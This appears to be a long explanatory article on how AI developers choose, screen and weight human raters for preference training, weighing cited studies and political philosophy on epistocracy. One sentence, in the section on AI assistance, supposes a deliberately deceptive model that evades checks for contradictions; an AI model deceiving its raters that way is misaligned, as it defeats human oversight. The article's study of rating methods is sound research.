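The improvement depends almost entirely on how accurately the AI judge detects each type of bias. The share of unbiased answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types it detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was below 55%. The researchers had already corrected the judge before calculating these accuracies, using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which it was consistently wrong and reversing its verdicts on them.

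After that correction, the judge correctly identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time. A developer could use its verdicts as the labels and ignore the raters. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random betas but not with this simpler option, so their experiment does not show that the human ratings contributed anything. They also acknowledge that letting an AI model override people's explicit choices risks paternalism.

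### Who decides that a model has improved?

If most raters misread percentages, a test set labelled by majority vote of the same pool will contain the same mistake. Giving the more numerate raters more weight would then improve the reward model but lower its test score.

An AI judge may be numerate, but it has its own biases. RGPO's largest gain on MultiPref was 16.3 points in AlpacaEval 2 win rate, from training Qwen2.5-7B with SimPO. The gain fell to 7.0 points after the benchmark adjusted for length, so the judge seems to have favored longer answers as well as better ones.

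The experiment by Luo and colleagues gives opposite results on two measures of success, the win rate assigned by a reward model and how often the chatbot's preferences match comparisons that the researchers had set aside and not reversed.

| Labels reversed | Win rate, ordinary DPO | Win rate, weighted DPO | Matches held-out labels, ordinary DPO | Matches held-out labels, weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
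| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 66.7% | 65.1% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 65.3% | 61.2% |

Weighting more than makes up for the reversed labels when the reward model scores the chatbot's answers, but it makes the chatbot worse at predicting the preferences in the held-out labels, by four points when 30% of labels are reversed. Luo and colleagues conclude that matching held-out labels is a poor guide to the quality of answers. The reward model may instead favour different answers from those preferred by whoever labelled the data. New human judges could have settled the question, but none of these four studies of weighting asked people to judge the trained models' answers.

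Ghiasvand and colleagues used gold labels, which are a better standard when an item has a clear answer. But whether a comment is toxic is partly a matter of opinion, so a worker who agrees with the gold label may be typical rather than accurate.

### Screening

Screening amounts to giving some raters a weight of zero and the rest equal weights, and it can work nearly as well as optimal weighting. In the panel of five, keeping only the best rater gives 90% accuracy, and no other weighting does better. Adding two more raters who are right 60% of the time would raise the accuracy of optimal weighting to only 90.1%. Screening wastes more information when many raters are moderately good and none stands out.

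The first developers of RLHF chatbots used different criteria to choose raters. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025), OpenAI favoured raters who agreed with one another. Anthropic chose people who wrote well, on the hypothesis that they would also better judge which answers were helpful and harmless. A third team gave more responsibility to a "super group" of raters who often agreed with experts. Developers also commonly asked for a minimum level of education, or for fluency in both languages for translation tasks.

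Choosing raters who agree with one another guarantees high agreement, so that agreement is not evidence that they are right. A writing test measures a skill that seems relevant, but someone who writes well can still misread a percentage.

More recent data collection does not always involve strict screening. MultiPref includes preferences from both ordinary crowd workers and domain experts. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers to their own question and asks which they prefer, but it cannot test those users beforehand. They know what they wanted to ask but have no particular reason to read both answers carefully.

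Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to identify careless users after they have compared answers. The developer generates the two answers in each comparison with different models, one known to be better. A user who clicks at random will choose the better model's answer 50% of the time. If attentive users choose it 74% of the time, a user who pays attention on a fifth of occasions will choose it about 55% of the time. After 50 comparisons, the developer can usually tell attentive users from careless ones without reading the answers.

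Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each. Attentive users always chose the answer that a reward model scored higher, while careless users often chose at random. They then dropped the least attentive 20% of users and trained a chatbot on the remaining ratings. Its win rate against the original model was one to six points higher than that of a chatbot trained on everyone's ratings.

Stricter screening helped up to a point, after which the loss of data outweighed the gain in quality. Keeping 80% of users worked best when most were attentive, and a stricter cut-off was better when more were careless. The method also depends on a real difference between the two models. When both answers came from the same model, the win rate was 59% with or without screening, although perfect knowledge of who was attentive would have raised it to 67%.

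These results are an upper bound on what to expect from real users, because all attentive users in the simulation had the same preferences. A real user who is attentive but prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would be classified as careless. The evaluation also favoured the method, because reward-model scores determined the attentive users' choices and also measured the chatbot's improvement.

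A convincing experiment would recruit two groups of real raters, one screened by a test and one unscreened, collect the same number of comparisons from each, and train a reward model on each set. Independent judges would then compare the results. No published study seems to have done this. A fair version would also hold the total cost constant, since the money spent on screening could buy more ratings instead.

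### Clearer figures and permission to abstain

Training or assisting raters has an advantage over screening them because the developer does not have to turn anyone away. If less numerate raters misjudge the drug answers because of the percentages, a panel next to each answer could show the same figures as counts per 1,000 people. No published study seems to have tested whether this improves ratings of AI answers.

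Such a panel would be harder to build than it sounds, because "cuts the risk by 50%" cannot be turned into a count without the original risk, which the 50% answer leaves out. The panel would have to take that figure from the other answer or an outside source, so the rater would know more than a user who sees only the 50% answer. This would help her judge whether the answer is accurate and complete, but it could also make her overlook how misleading the answer is on its own.

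A simpler aid is a "cannot judge" button. Suppose three raters each independently know the better answer for 60% of pairs and guess on the rest. Each is right 80% of the time, and their majority is right 90% of the time. If they press the button instead of guessing, and the developer tosses a coin when all three press it, the result is right 97% of the time.

MultiPref offers some evidence because its raters marked how confident they were in each choice. In the control experiment shown in the RGPO table, the researchers dropped the ratings marked "not-confident" or "random-guess", which made up only 4% of the total. The Arena-Hard score rose by 1.5 points, about half the gain from the full RGPO method, while the two AlpacaEval scores moved in opposite directions. The change comes from one training run and could be due to chance.

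MultiPref's raters called themselves absolutely or fairly confident in 96% of their choices, even though they often disagreed with one another. A "cannot judge" button removes guesses that raters know are guesses, but not confident mistakes, such as those of a rater who is sure that 50% is a big improvement.

### Help from an AI model

Recchia and colleagues tested two kinds of AI assistance in their experiments on law, medicine and Lojban. The AI model answered three-quarters of the questions correctly. In the first experiment, half of the 192 participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the benefit was not reliable in the planned statistical test.

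The two-sided arguments made people less inclined to follow the model and more accurate on the questions it got wrong. However, people who read them gave less accurate probabilities overall, probably because the model was usually right and they trusted it less. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies had no detectable effect.

Each participant faced exactly one question that the model had already got wrong. Based on a rough calculation from the published figures, 72 of the 192 participants (38%) answered that question correctly, which is below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. On the other three questions, they were right about 82% of the time.

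Some of the 72 successes were not due to good judgment. In 20, the model had given the wrong answer beforehand but gave the right one during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deliberately deceptive.

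In the second experiment, about half of the 106 freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers online also received a list of GPT-4-written questions to research. Those with the list averaged 73% correct, and those without it averaged 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have helped.

In both groups, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Confidence in the right answers rose more, so the research was of some use, but people seem to have counted any confirmation of a detail as support for the whole answer. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer.

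In an earlier, more encouraging study, people and an AI model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that on factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy works only while people know things that the model does not, which is increasingly rare. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple forms of assistance and that their results provide little evidence about more elaborate ones.

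Another ten freelancers did the second experiment's task without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with between 4 and 6 in the other two groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. With 48 questions each, chance alone would produce a spread of about 6 points, so there was little sign of any real difference in skill among the people who saw GPT-4's answers. The researchers trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on records of the two best performers' research to teach it their methods, but this did not make it more accurate.

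The comparison involved only ten people, too few for firm conclusions, but it suggests that AI assistance can hold back the best raters while helping the worst. It can also lead raters to make mistakes on the same questions, because they follow the same model. If a developer shows raters an AI model's verdict before they judge, they may all look about equally reliable, and neither weighting nor a majority vote may be able to correct their mistakes.

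## Does selecting raters change whose values a model learns?

Weighting and screening raters gives some of them more influence over a model than others. This improves the model if the favoured raters differ from the rest only in skill. But if they also want different things from a chatbot, the model shifts towards their preferences, and accuracy figures may not show the shift.

### Consistent raters see more harm

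Ghafouri and colleagues split the 100 PluriHarms raters at the median inconsistency ratio (the spread of a rater's harm scores within one theme, relative to her scores overall). The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, on a 100-point scale. Across individuals, the ratio correlated at −0.65 with the average harm score (95% interval about −0.75 to −0.52). A safety filter trained only on the more consistent half would probably block more requests.

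To test whether selecting raters changes verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 requests and recorded whether most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. In the abstract, they say that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of the verdicts, but 17 of 150 is 11.3%. The published figure seems to be the sum of the two counts (28 of 150, or 18.7%), which includes the 11 changes that came from keeping only the less consistent raters.

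The full pool consists of the two halves, so if both halves lean the same way on a request, the full pool does too. The 17 and the 11 should therefore be different requests, and their sum, 28, is roughly the number of requests on which the two halves lean in opposite directions.

Any two halves of 100 people would contradict each other on some close calls. If the share of raters who score a request above 50 is spread evenly between 10% and 90% across requests, a random split would produce about 15 contradictions. Consistency therefore seems to matter, but chance could account for half of the observed contradictions. Close calls are also unusually common in this dataset. *PluriHarms* was designed to study disagreement, so its target was to take 64% of the requests from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

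### How much of this is the scale?

The correlation of −0.65 may partly result from a scale that stops at 0 and 100. Suppose two hypothetical raters make no random errors and see the same differences between requests. The strict rater adds 30 points to every score and the lenient rater subtracts 30, but neither can go above 100 or below 0.

| Rater | Five self-harm requests | Five milder requests | Average | Inconsistency ratio for self-harm |
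|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80, 90, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 77 | 0.17 |
| Lenient | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 20 | 23 | 0.53 |

The strict rater looks three times as consistent because the scale's upper limit pushes her self-harm scores together. The lower limit does the same to the lenient rater's scores for milder requests, so the effect would cancel out if those requests formed a harm theme too. It probably doesn't cancel completely, because the language models that sorted the requests assigned a theme only if a request explicitly involved that harm, which likely gave the worst requests the most labels. Scoring the real requests with simulated raters who differ only in strictness would show how much of the correlation comes from the scale.

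A careful rater can also get a high ratio by noticing real differences within a theme. Someone who gives 95 to everything that mentions self-harm gets a low ratio, which counts as excellent. The dataset was deliberately designed to include real differences within themes. A language model wrote eleven versions of each of 5,692 seed requests, ranging from benign to clearly harmful, and 150 of the results were chosen. People's average scores followed the intended harm levels fairly well (a correlation of 0.59).

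Selecting strict raters shifts the values a model learns. It also improves reliability if those raters really are more reliable, but not if the ratio mostly reflects the scale or blanket rules.

### Agreement scores penalize minorities

Developers who don't have repeated ratings often judge raters by how much they agree with other raters. Suppose 80% of a pool prefer answers with full figures and 20% prefer short, encouraging ones. The two groups prefer the same answer in half of all pairs and opposite answers in the other half. All raters are equally careful and pick the answer they prefer 90% of the time.

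Raters in the larger camp match that camp's view on 90% of pairs. Raters in the smaller camp match the larger camp's view on 90% of the shared pairs and 10% of the contested ones, or 50% overall. Under the optimal vote weights from the previous section, a score of 90% gives a weight of 2.20 and a score of 50% gives a weight of zero. The smaller camp's votes therefore count for nothing, even on the shared pairs, where its members are as accurate as the larger camp's. If the camps differed on 60% of pairs instead of half, the smaller camp's weight would be slightly negative, and the algorithm would count each of its choices as a vote for the other option.

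| Pairs | Larger camp's answer wins, equal votes | Score gap | Larger camp's answer wins, agreement weights | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps agree | 90% | 2.2 | 90% | 2.2 |
| The camps disagree | 74% | 1.0 | 90% | 2.2 |

When raters' votes count equally, the reward model at least learns a smaller difference in score between two answers if raters disagree about them. After weighting, it learns as large a difference on contested questions as on the others, so reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot equally hard toward the higher-scoring answer on both.

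Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often this happens with real raters. They needed datasets that still included raters the original researchers had identified as spammers, and only two of the 22 they considered did. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, judged the safety of 350 items for a study of conversational AI. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their working lives.

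The researchers used three common methods to rank raters by how they labeled, then removed the lowest scorers. On the Mechanical Turk survey, no method classified workers more accurately than assuming that everyone was honest. On the safety data, two methods did slightly better than that assumption, but only when they removed few people. Once more than about 5% of raters had been removed, every method moved the average labels further from those of the genuine raters. The methods often removed people who disagreed and kept the spammers.

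In simulations, all three easily caught people who clicked at random, but they failed on real spammers because most of those labelled much as everyone else did. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer, and someone who always gives the most common answer agrees with others fairly often.

If the developer shuffles the order of the answers in preference comparisons, a rater who always clicks on the left one will match the majority about half the time. An agreement score would flag her, but it would also flag the attentive raters in the smaller camp, who score the same 50%.

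### Who passes a numeracy test?

Selecting raters with a numeracy test can change the mix of people who do the rating, even though the test does not compare their opinions. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people aged 16 to 65 in about 30 countries, finds large differences in numeracy between countries and between levels of education. On average, people nearing retirement score lower than people around 30, and men score somewhat higher than women.

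Even modest differences between groups matter if the test is strict. The table assumes equal numbers of applicants from two groups whose scores follow bell curves of the same width.

| Gap between the groups' averages | Lower-scoring group's share of the pool if half of the other group passes | Its share if a tenth of the other group passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 46% | 41% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 38% | 27% |
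| 0.8 standard deviations | 30% | 16% |

Suppose half the raters in a pool are graduates, and 60% of the graduates but only 30% of the non-graduates pass the test. Whether or not they pass, 35% of the graduates and 75% of the non-graduates favour the 50% answer from the drug example. That answer therefore has 55% support in the full pool. Among those who pass, graduates outnumber non-graduates two to one, so support falls to 48% and the answer loses its majority, even though no rater has changed their mind.

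The test would also change the result if it worked as the developer hoped. Suppose that only 55% of the non-graduates who pass favour the 50% answer, perhaps because those who fail are more likely to misread it. Support among all who pass would then be 42%, and giving graduates and non-graduates equal influence again would raise support only to 45%. Of the 13-point fall from the original 55%, three points come from the changed mix of graduates and non-graduates, and ten come from differences between the non-graduates who pass and those who fail.

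A developer can make this calculation by letting everyone rate some pairs before the screening takes effect. The calculation does not prove that the ten points reflect skill, because the non-graduates who pass may also have different values. Explaining the figures to those who failed and asking them to rate the pairs again would help settle the question.

Men and more educated people, who tend to be more numerate, gave lower harm scores in PluriHarms. Selecting raters with a numeracy test would therefore probably make that pool more lenient about harm, while selecting them by the inconsistency ratio made it stricter. A developer could defend either step as quality control. The numeracy test would probably have a small effect, because all the measured traits together explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when the model included interactions between traits.

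Many projects already screen raters by traits, though seldom by numeracy. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study of how explanations change people's judgments of plausibility, used Prolific raters in the US whose main language was English. They also needed at least an undergraduate degree and an approval rate of 99% or 100%. The study recruited equal numbers of men and women to limit gender bias, but it could not have balanced education in the same way because it admitted only graduates.

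Asking people to return for a later study also screens them. PRISM had 1,500 participants, half of them under 35, and 530 people took part in the follow-up, *PRISM-X* (2026). The share aged 18 to 24 fell from 19.8% to 14.9%, while the share aged 55 to 64 rose from 13.1% to 18.1%. A developer who measures reliability over several weeks may therefore end up with an older pool before removing anyone.

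### Influence by age and nationality

Letting beta depend on raters' traits is harder to notice than screening raters by a trait, because it changes how much influence people have without leaving a gap in the pool. In Liu, Lu and Sun's PRISM model, an American aged 55 to 64 who is somewhat familiar with language models has a beta of 1.64 when beta is set to 1 for the comparison groups.

When two answers have similar scores, each choice separates them in proportion to the rater's beta. If 100 of these Americans lean towards one answer, balancing them takes 164 people from the comparison groups who lean equally far towards the other. For age alone, 100 people aged 55 to 64 balance 128 people in the comparison group.

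This influence depends on the rater's group, not on how well she rates. A careless 60-year-old gets a higher beta than an otherwise similar but careful person from the comparison group. With individual betas, each person's value could be based on her own ratings.

The estimates can also reinforce themselves. If the current scores fit Americans' choices slightly better, Americans get a higher beta. The next scores then follow their choices more closely, which raises their beta again. Liu, Lu and Sun describe a rater with a beta of zero or less as showing non-expert or even adversarial behaviour, but a careful group with opposite tastes would also get such a beta.

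Giving older raters more influence is not necessarily a distortion. PRISM's pool is young, so if the developer wants to represent an older population, older raters' higher betas could partly correct the imbalance. But that would be a coincidence, because the betas are fitted to predict choices, without any information about the population.

### Do the differences reach the trained model?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on different groups' ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers from a shared set of 1,761, scoring each answer on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness.

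Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating.

The researchers then trained seven language models with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Answers from models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than answers from models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was about five points higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. The choice of raters therefore measurably changes a model's behaviour, even when the amount of data stays the same.

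It is less clear that each model learned its group's values. Conservative and Black participants had given the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, which may have left less room for improvement in training. A lower score after training therefore does not mean these groups want less emotional awareness. One AI model, GPT-4o-mini, also judged all the answers by the same standard. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a better test would ask each group whether it prefers the model trained on its own ratings.

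Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. An answer had about three raters on average.

| Ratings used in training | Fall in toxicity, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| The average rating for each answer | 22.9 |
| The majority rating | 15.8 |
| One rater's rating | 14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

The researchers conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that filtering it out suppresses minority views. The results fit that conclusion but have simpler explanations. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so the last method had very little data left. Averaging did much better than using one rater with the same number of labels, but it also reduces random error, which would help even if everyone had the same values.

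### Anonymous ratings hide what people want on average

With ordinary preference data, a developer cannot avoid the problem by giving every rater the same weight and aiming for what people want on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that if raters belong to at least two types with different scores, no algorithm can learn the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons, however many it has.

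This is because very different populations can produce the same data. In the first population below, everyone slightly prefers answer A. In the second, three quarters of people moderately prefer A, and a quarter strongly prefer B.

| Population | How often people choose A | Overall share for A | Average score gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 55% | 55% | +0.20 |
| Divided | 73% for three quarters, 1% for one quarter | 55% | −0.40 |

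A is better on average in the first population and B in the second, but a developer who sees only the pooled choices cannot tell which population produced them.

Training on such data can also favour answers that few people want much. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader. The first type values a long summary at 4 points, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second reverses those values, and the third gives 1 point to the medium summary and 0 to the others. The medium summary has the lowest average (1 point, against 1.33 for each of the others), but it narrowly wins a majority of comparisons against both. With plenty of data, DPO ranks answers by how often they win against the alternatives in the dataset, so it would rank the medium summary first.

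Knowing which comparisons came from the same person helps, because raters who judged the pair in the table twice would repeat their choice about 50% of the time in the uniform population and 70% of the time in the divided one. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same rater to estimate how much people's score gaps vary, then add an approximate correction for this variance to the DPO formula. Full accuracy requires ratings from every type on each comparison, and even then a DPO-style method can learn the right answer only by discarding every comparison on which the types disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding these comparisons but takes much more resources.

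Averaging scores does not remove the effect of reliability either. In the divided population, suppose the people who strongly prefer B become distracted and choose A by mistake 20% of the time instead of 1%. Their values are the same, but under the Bradley-Terry model their gap shrinks from −4.6 to −1.4. The average becomes +0.40, so A scores higher. Distracted people therefore lose influence even when the developer intends to count everyone equally.

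### Scoring raters against themselves

The most obvious alternative to selecting raters for agreement with others is to select them for self-consistency. In the example with two camps, every rater would repeat her own choices 82% of the time, so the smaller camp would keep its full weight. Measuring self-consistency by repeating items can be inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

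Judging raters by whether they answer repeated questions consistently is less likely to penalize people with unusual preferences than people with weak ones, who often switch answers. If one group cares less than others about a topic, its members will look less reliable on that topic and lose influence over what the model learns.

To reduce this problem, the developer could repeat only pairs with an obvious winner. These repeats would catch only very careless raters, but Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest that a developer should remove very few people anyway. The researchers recommend also using evidence that doesn't depend on opinions, such as how long a rater takes and how she answers unambiguous test questions.

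### Screening within groups

Another remedy is to compare raters only with members of their own group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) assumes that each group has its own correct label for every item, and that a rater either gives her group's label or ignores the item and answers according to her own habits. The algorithm estimates the groups' labels and each rater's competence together, so someone who disagrees with the majority but agrees with her own group counts as competent.

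In simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority, NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one correct label for everyone. With real raters, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than models trained on majority votes or raw ratings, but the methods did not differ significantly for offensiveness.

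It takes a lot of data to identify a small group's labels. When the minority made up 30% of raters, NUTMEG identified its label 92% of the time with five ratings per item. When it made up 10%, even 15 ratings per item were too few. If each item gets five random raters, a group that makes up a tenth of the pool will have no rater on 59% of the items. If each comparison gets only one rating, a developer would have to use a separate reward model for each group to link the comparisons.

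The assumption that each group has one correct label is also doubtful. In the toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, agreement within each political, ethnic or gender group was only 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha. A conservative who disagrees with most conservatives would lose influence under NUTMEG just as a minority rater does under an ordinary agreement score.

Errors can also vary by group, which is a more serious problem for numeracy. If most non-graduates misread "cuts the risk by 50%", NUTMEG will treat the misreading as the correct label for non-graduates and rate the few who understood the figure as less reliable.

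### Reweighting after the test

A developer can also screen everyone by the same standard and then weight the raters to restore the original mix of people. If 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates take the numeracy test, 60 graduates and 30 non-graduates pass. Counting each non-graduate twice brings support for the 50% answer back from 48% to 55%, provided that those who pass think like the rest of their group. This weighting loses some precision, since the 90 weighted raters provide about as much information as 80 with equal weights.

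Weighting loses much more precision when the test is strict. With the same difference in numeracy, if 10% of graduates passed a test, only about 2% of non-graduates would. Each of the two remaining non-graduates would have to count five times as much as a graduate, and the 12 raters would give less precision than seven equally weighted raters. A single careless non-graduate could then change many results.

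Reweighting also corrects only for traits that the developer has recorded. If the test favours graduates and nobody asked raters about their degrees, a pool balanced by age and sex will still contain too many graduates. If the rules exclude non-graduates altogether, reweighting can't recover their preferences, and the developer has to recruit some of them.

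## Should more competent raters count for more?

A rater who converts percentages into counts can better judge whether a chatbot's figures are right, but that does not mean her preferences about condolence letters should count for more than anyone else's. How much competence should count depends on why the developer uses human raters, which developers seldom explain.

### Three jobs for a rater

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may give evidence, either about a fact (is this dose safe?) or about what a community thinks (do people find this word offensive?). Or they may exercise authority, deciding as members of the public how the chatbot should behave.

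A rater's role determines what a designer should do when she disagrees with him. If he is only extending her judgment, she can overrule him. If he is giving evidence, the disagreement is a reason to reconsider her view. If he and his fellow raters have authority, she should comply even if she believes they are wrong.

| What raters do | Whom to select | How to check them | How to combine their verdicts |
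|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Against the designers' own labels, or against one another | One verdict per item, with disagreement treated as noise |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Against one another | Usually one verdict per item |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement | Keep the share on each side |
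| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample of the public | Not by agreement | By a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

Authority is the hardest role for raters to fill. Signing up for rating work doesn't give anyone the right to decide for others. The paper argues that a group of raters could have some authority if it were a random and representative sample and the developer agreed to be bound by its decisions. Ordinary pools of crowd workers are not random samples, and developers rarely agree to be bound.

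Real projects treat raters partly as extensions of the researchers and partly as sources of independent evidence. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its researchers treated raters as extensions of themselves. They wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. But they also asked applicants how well they could recognize speech that was sensitive for different groups, which matters only if raters know something the researchers don't. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement, as if collecting independent evidence. But they also discussed hard cases with the workers in a Slack channel, which makes the evidence less independent.

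Vague instructions lead raters to take on different roles within the same dataset. OpenAI told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One rater could take that as a question about company policy, another about her own opinion, and a third about what most people think. All three could be competent and still disagree, which would lower at least one rater's reliability score.

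Evidence and authority can be combined. A defendant, for example, has reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the court picked the jurors at random. Extension is incompatible with authority, because removing raters who disagree with the designers destroys the independence that authority requires. A company that claims to follow the public while selecting raters this way also shifts blame for the model's behaviour onto people who never controlled it.

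The paper counts jury learning as an example of authority. This method models each rater separately and lets the developer choose the mix of people whose predicted verdicts count. But the choice of jury decides the contested cases, so the developer keeps most of the authority. Collective Constitutional AI is a closer fit, because a group from outside the company chooses the principles and a language model applies them.

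### When a majority is likely to be right

Political philosophers have argued for much longer about whether knowledgeable people should have more say. They usually start from a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently has the same probability, above 50%, of being right. The larger the group, the more likely its majority is to be right, and the probability approaches 100%. If each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right 84% of the time and the majority of 1,001 voters 99.9% of the time.

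Laplace pointed out in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* that, by the same arithmetic, a larger assembly does worse when a common prejudice makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If each voter is right 45% of the time, the majority of 1,001 voters is almost certain to be wrong.

The assumption that fails most often is that raters err independently of one another. Even raters who never meet read the same sentence, and a misleading sentence misleads many of them at once. One repair is to assume only that raters err independently within each kind of item, misleading or not misleading. But most raters will be wrong on the misleading items, which breaks the assumption that every rater is right more often than not.

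A hypothetical pool of raters shows how much shared errors matter. Each rater is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of pairs, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which contain a misleading percentage. Each rater is therefore right 62% of the time overall. If all errors were independent, the majority of 101 such raters would be right on 99% of pairs. Instead, the majority would be right on about 80%, even with another thousand raters, because it would get nearly all the ordinary pairs right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

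Condorcet also assumed that voters are equally competent. When they are not, adding weaker voters to an equal vote can make the result worse. For questions of fact, the reasoning that favours majorities therefore also favours using the log-odds weights described earlier, if the developer knows how accurate each person is. It does not favour letting only a small elite vote, because even the weakest votes do no harm when they are weighted correctly. Aristotle argued that even the wisest person would decide better together with the next wisest, and correct weighting extends his point to everyone.

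This applies only if one answer is correct regardless of what the voters think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of taste may have no correct answer, and that political questions are often ambiguous. In an election, for example, voters may be choosing whoever would best serve the public good or whoever would best satisfy people's preferences. The question "Which answer is more helpful?" is also ambiguous.

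### Extra votes for the educated

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill proposed what amounts to a numeracy test for voters. Anyone registering to vote would have to copy an English sentence and do a sum in the rule of three, such as finding the price of five yards of cloth when three yards cost 12 shillings. He insisted that the state first had to make schooling accessible to everyone.

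Mill wanted everyone who met this minimum to have a vote, and some people to have several. University graduates, members of the professions, and foremen, merchants and bankers with a few years' experience would qualify for extra votes. He rejected wealth as a criterion in principle, and he wanted voluntary examinations so that even the poorest person could earn extra votes. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he meant the scheme to be permanent, though some later readers thought it was temporary.

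Mill preferred weighting votes to screening voters, to borrow the terms used for raters. He thought anyone would rightly feel insulted at having no say, but only a fool would mind others having more. People without a vote also get overlooked, even by well-meaning rulers.

Mill also insisted that the people with extra votes must never be able to outvote everyone else, or they would pass laws in their own interest. Weights chosen purely for accuracy ignore that limit. In a pool with 20 raters who are right 90% of the time and 80 who are right 60% of the time, log-odds weights give the 20 a combined weight of 44 and the 80 a combined weight of 32, so the 20 can outvote the 80. That is appropriate for arithmetic questions, but on questions where the two groups want different things, it is the outcome Mill feared.

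The philosopher Jason Brennan is the best-known modern defender of such ideas. Rule by the knowledgeable is now called epistocracy, and *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* (Ingham and Wiens, 2021) describes several of his versions. One requires people to pass an exam to vote. In another, "government by simulated oracle", everyone can take a survey that records their political preferences, background and political knowledge. Statisticians then estimate what the same population would want if everyone had a perfect knowledge score.

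A developer could build the same oracle from ratings and numeracy scores. Its estimate would be right only if understanding the numbers would lead people who failed the numeracy test to choose like those who passed.

### What the competent may have in common

Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) divides the argument for rule by the knowledgeable into three claims: political questions have true answers, a few people know them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that only a few people know them. David Estlund disputes the third claim.

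Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), grants that a better-educated population would govern itself more wisely. But he denies that everyone must therefore accept extra votes for the educated when only some people are educated. His "demographic objection" is that educated people may also share something that damages their judgment. If they were more racist than the rest, for instance, their racism could cancel out the benefit of their schooling. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that no reasonable citizen could reject, so a reasonable objection has force even if it might turn out to be mistaken.

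Ingham and Wiens make this a general statistical point. Statins lower the risk of heart disease, yet people who take them may have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at risk. In the same way, knowledge may improve the judgment of anyone who gains it, even if the people who have it judge no better than those who don't.

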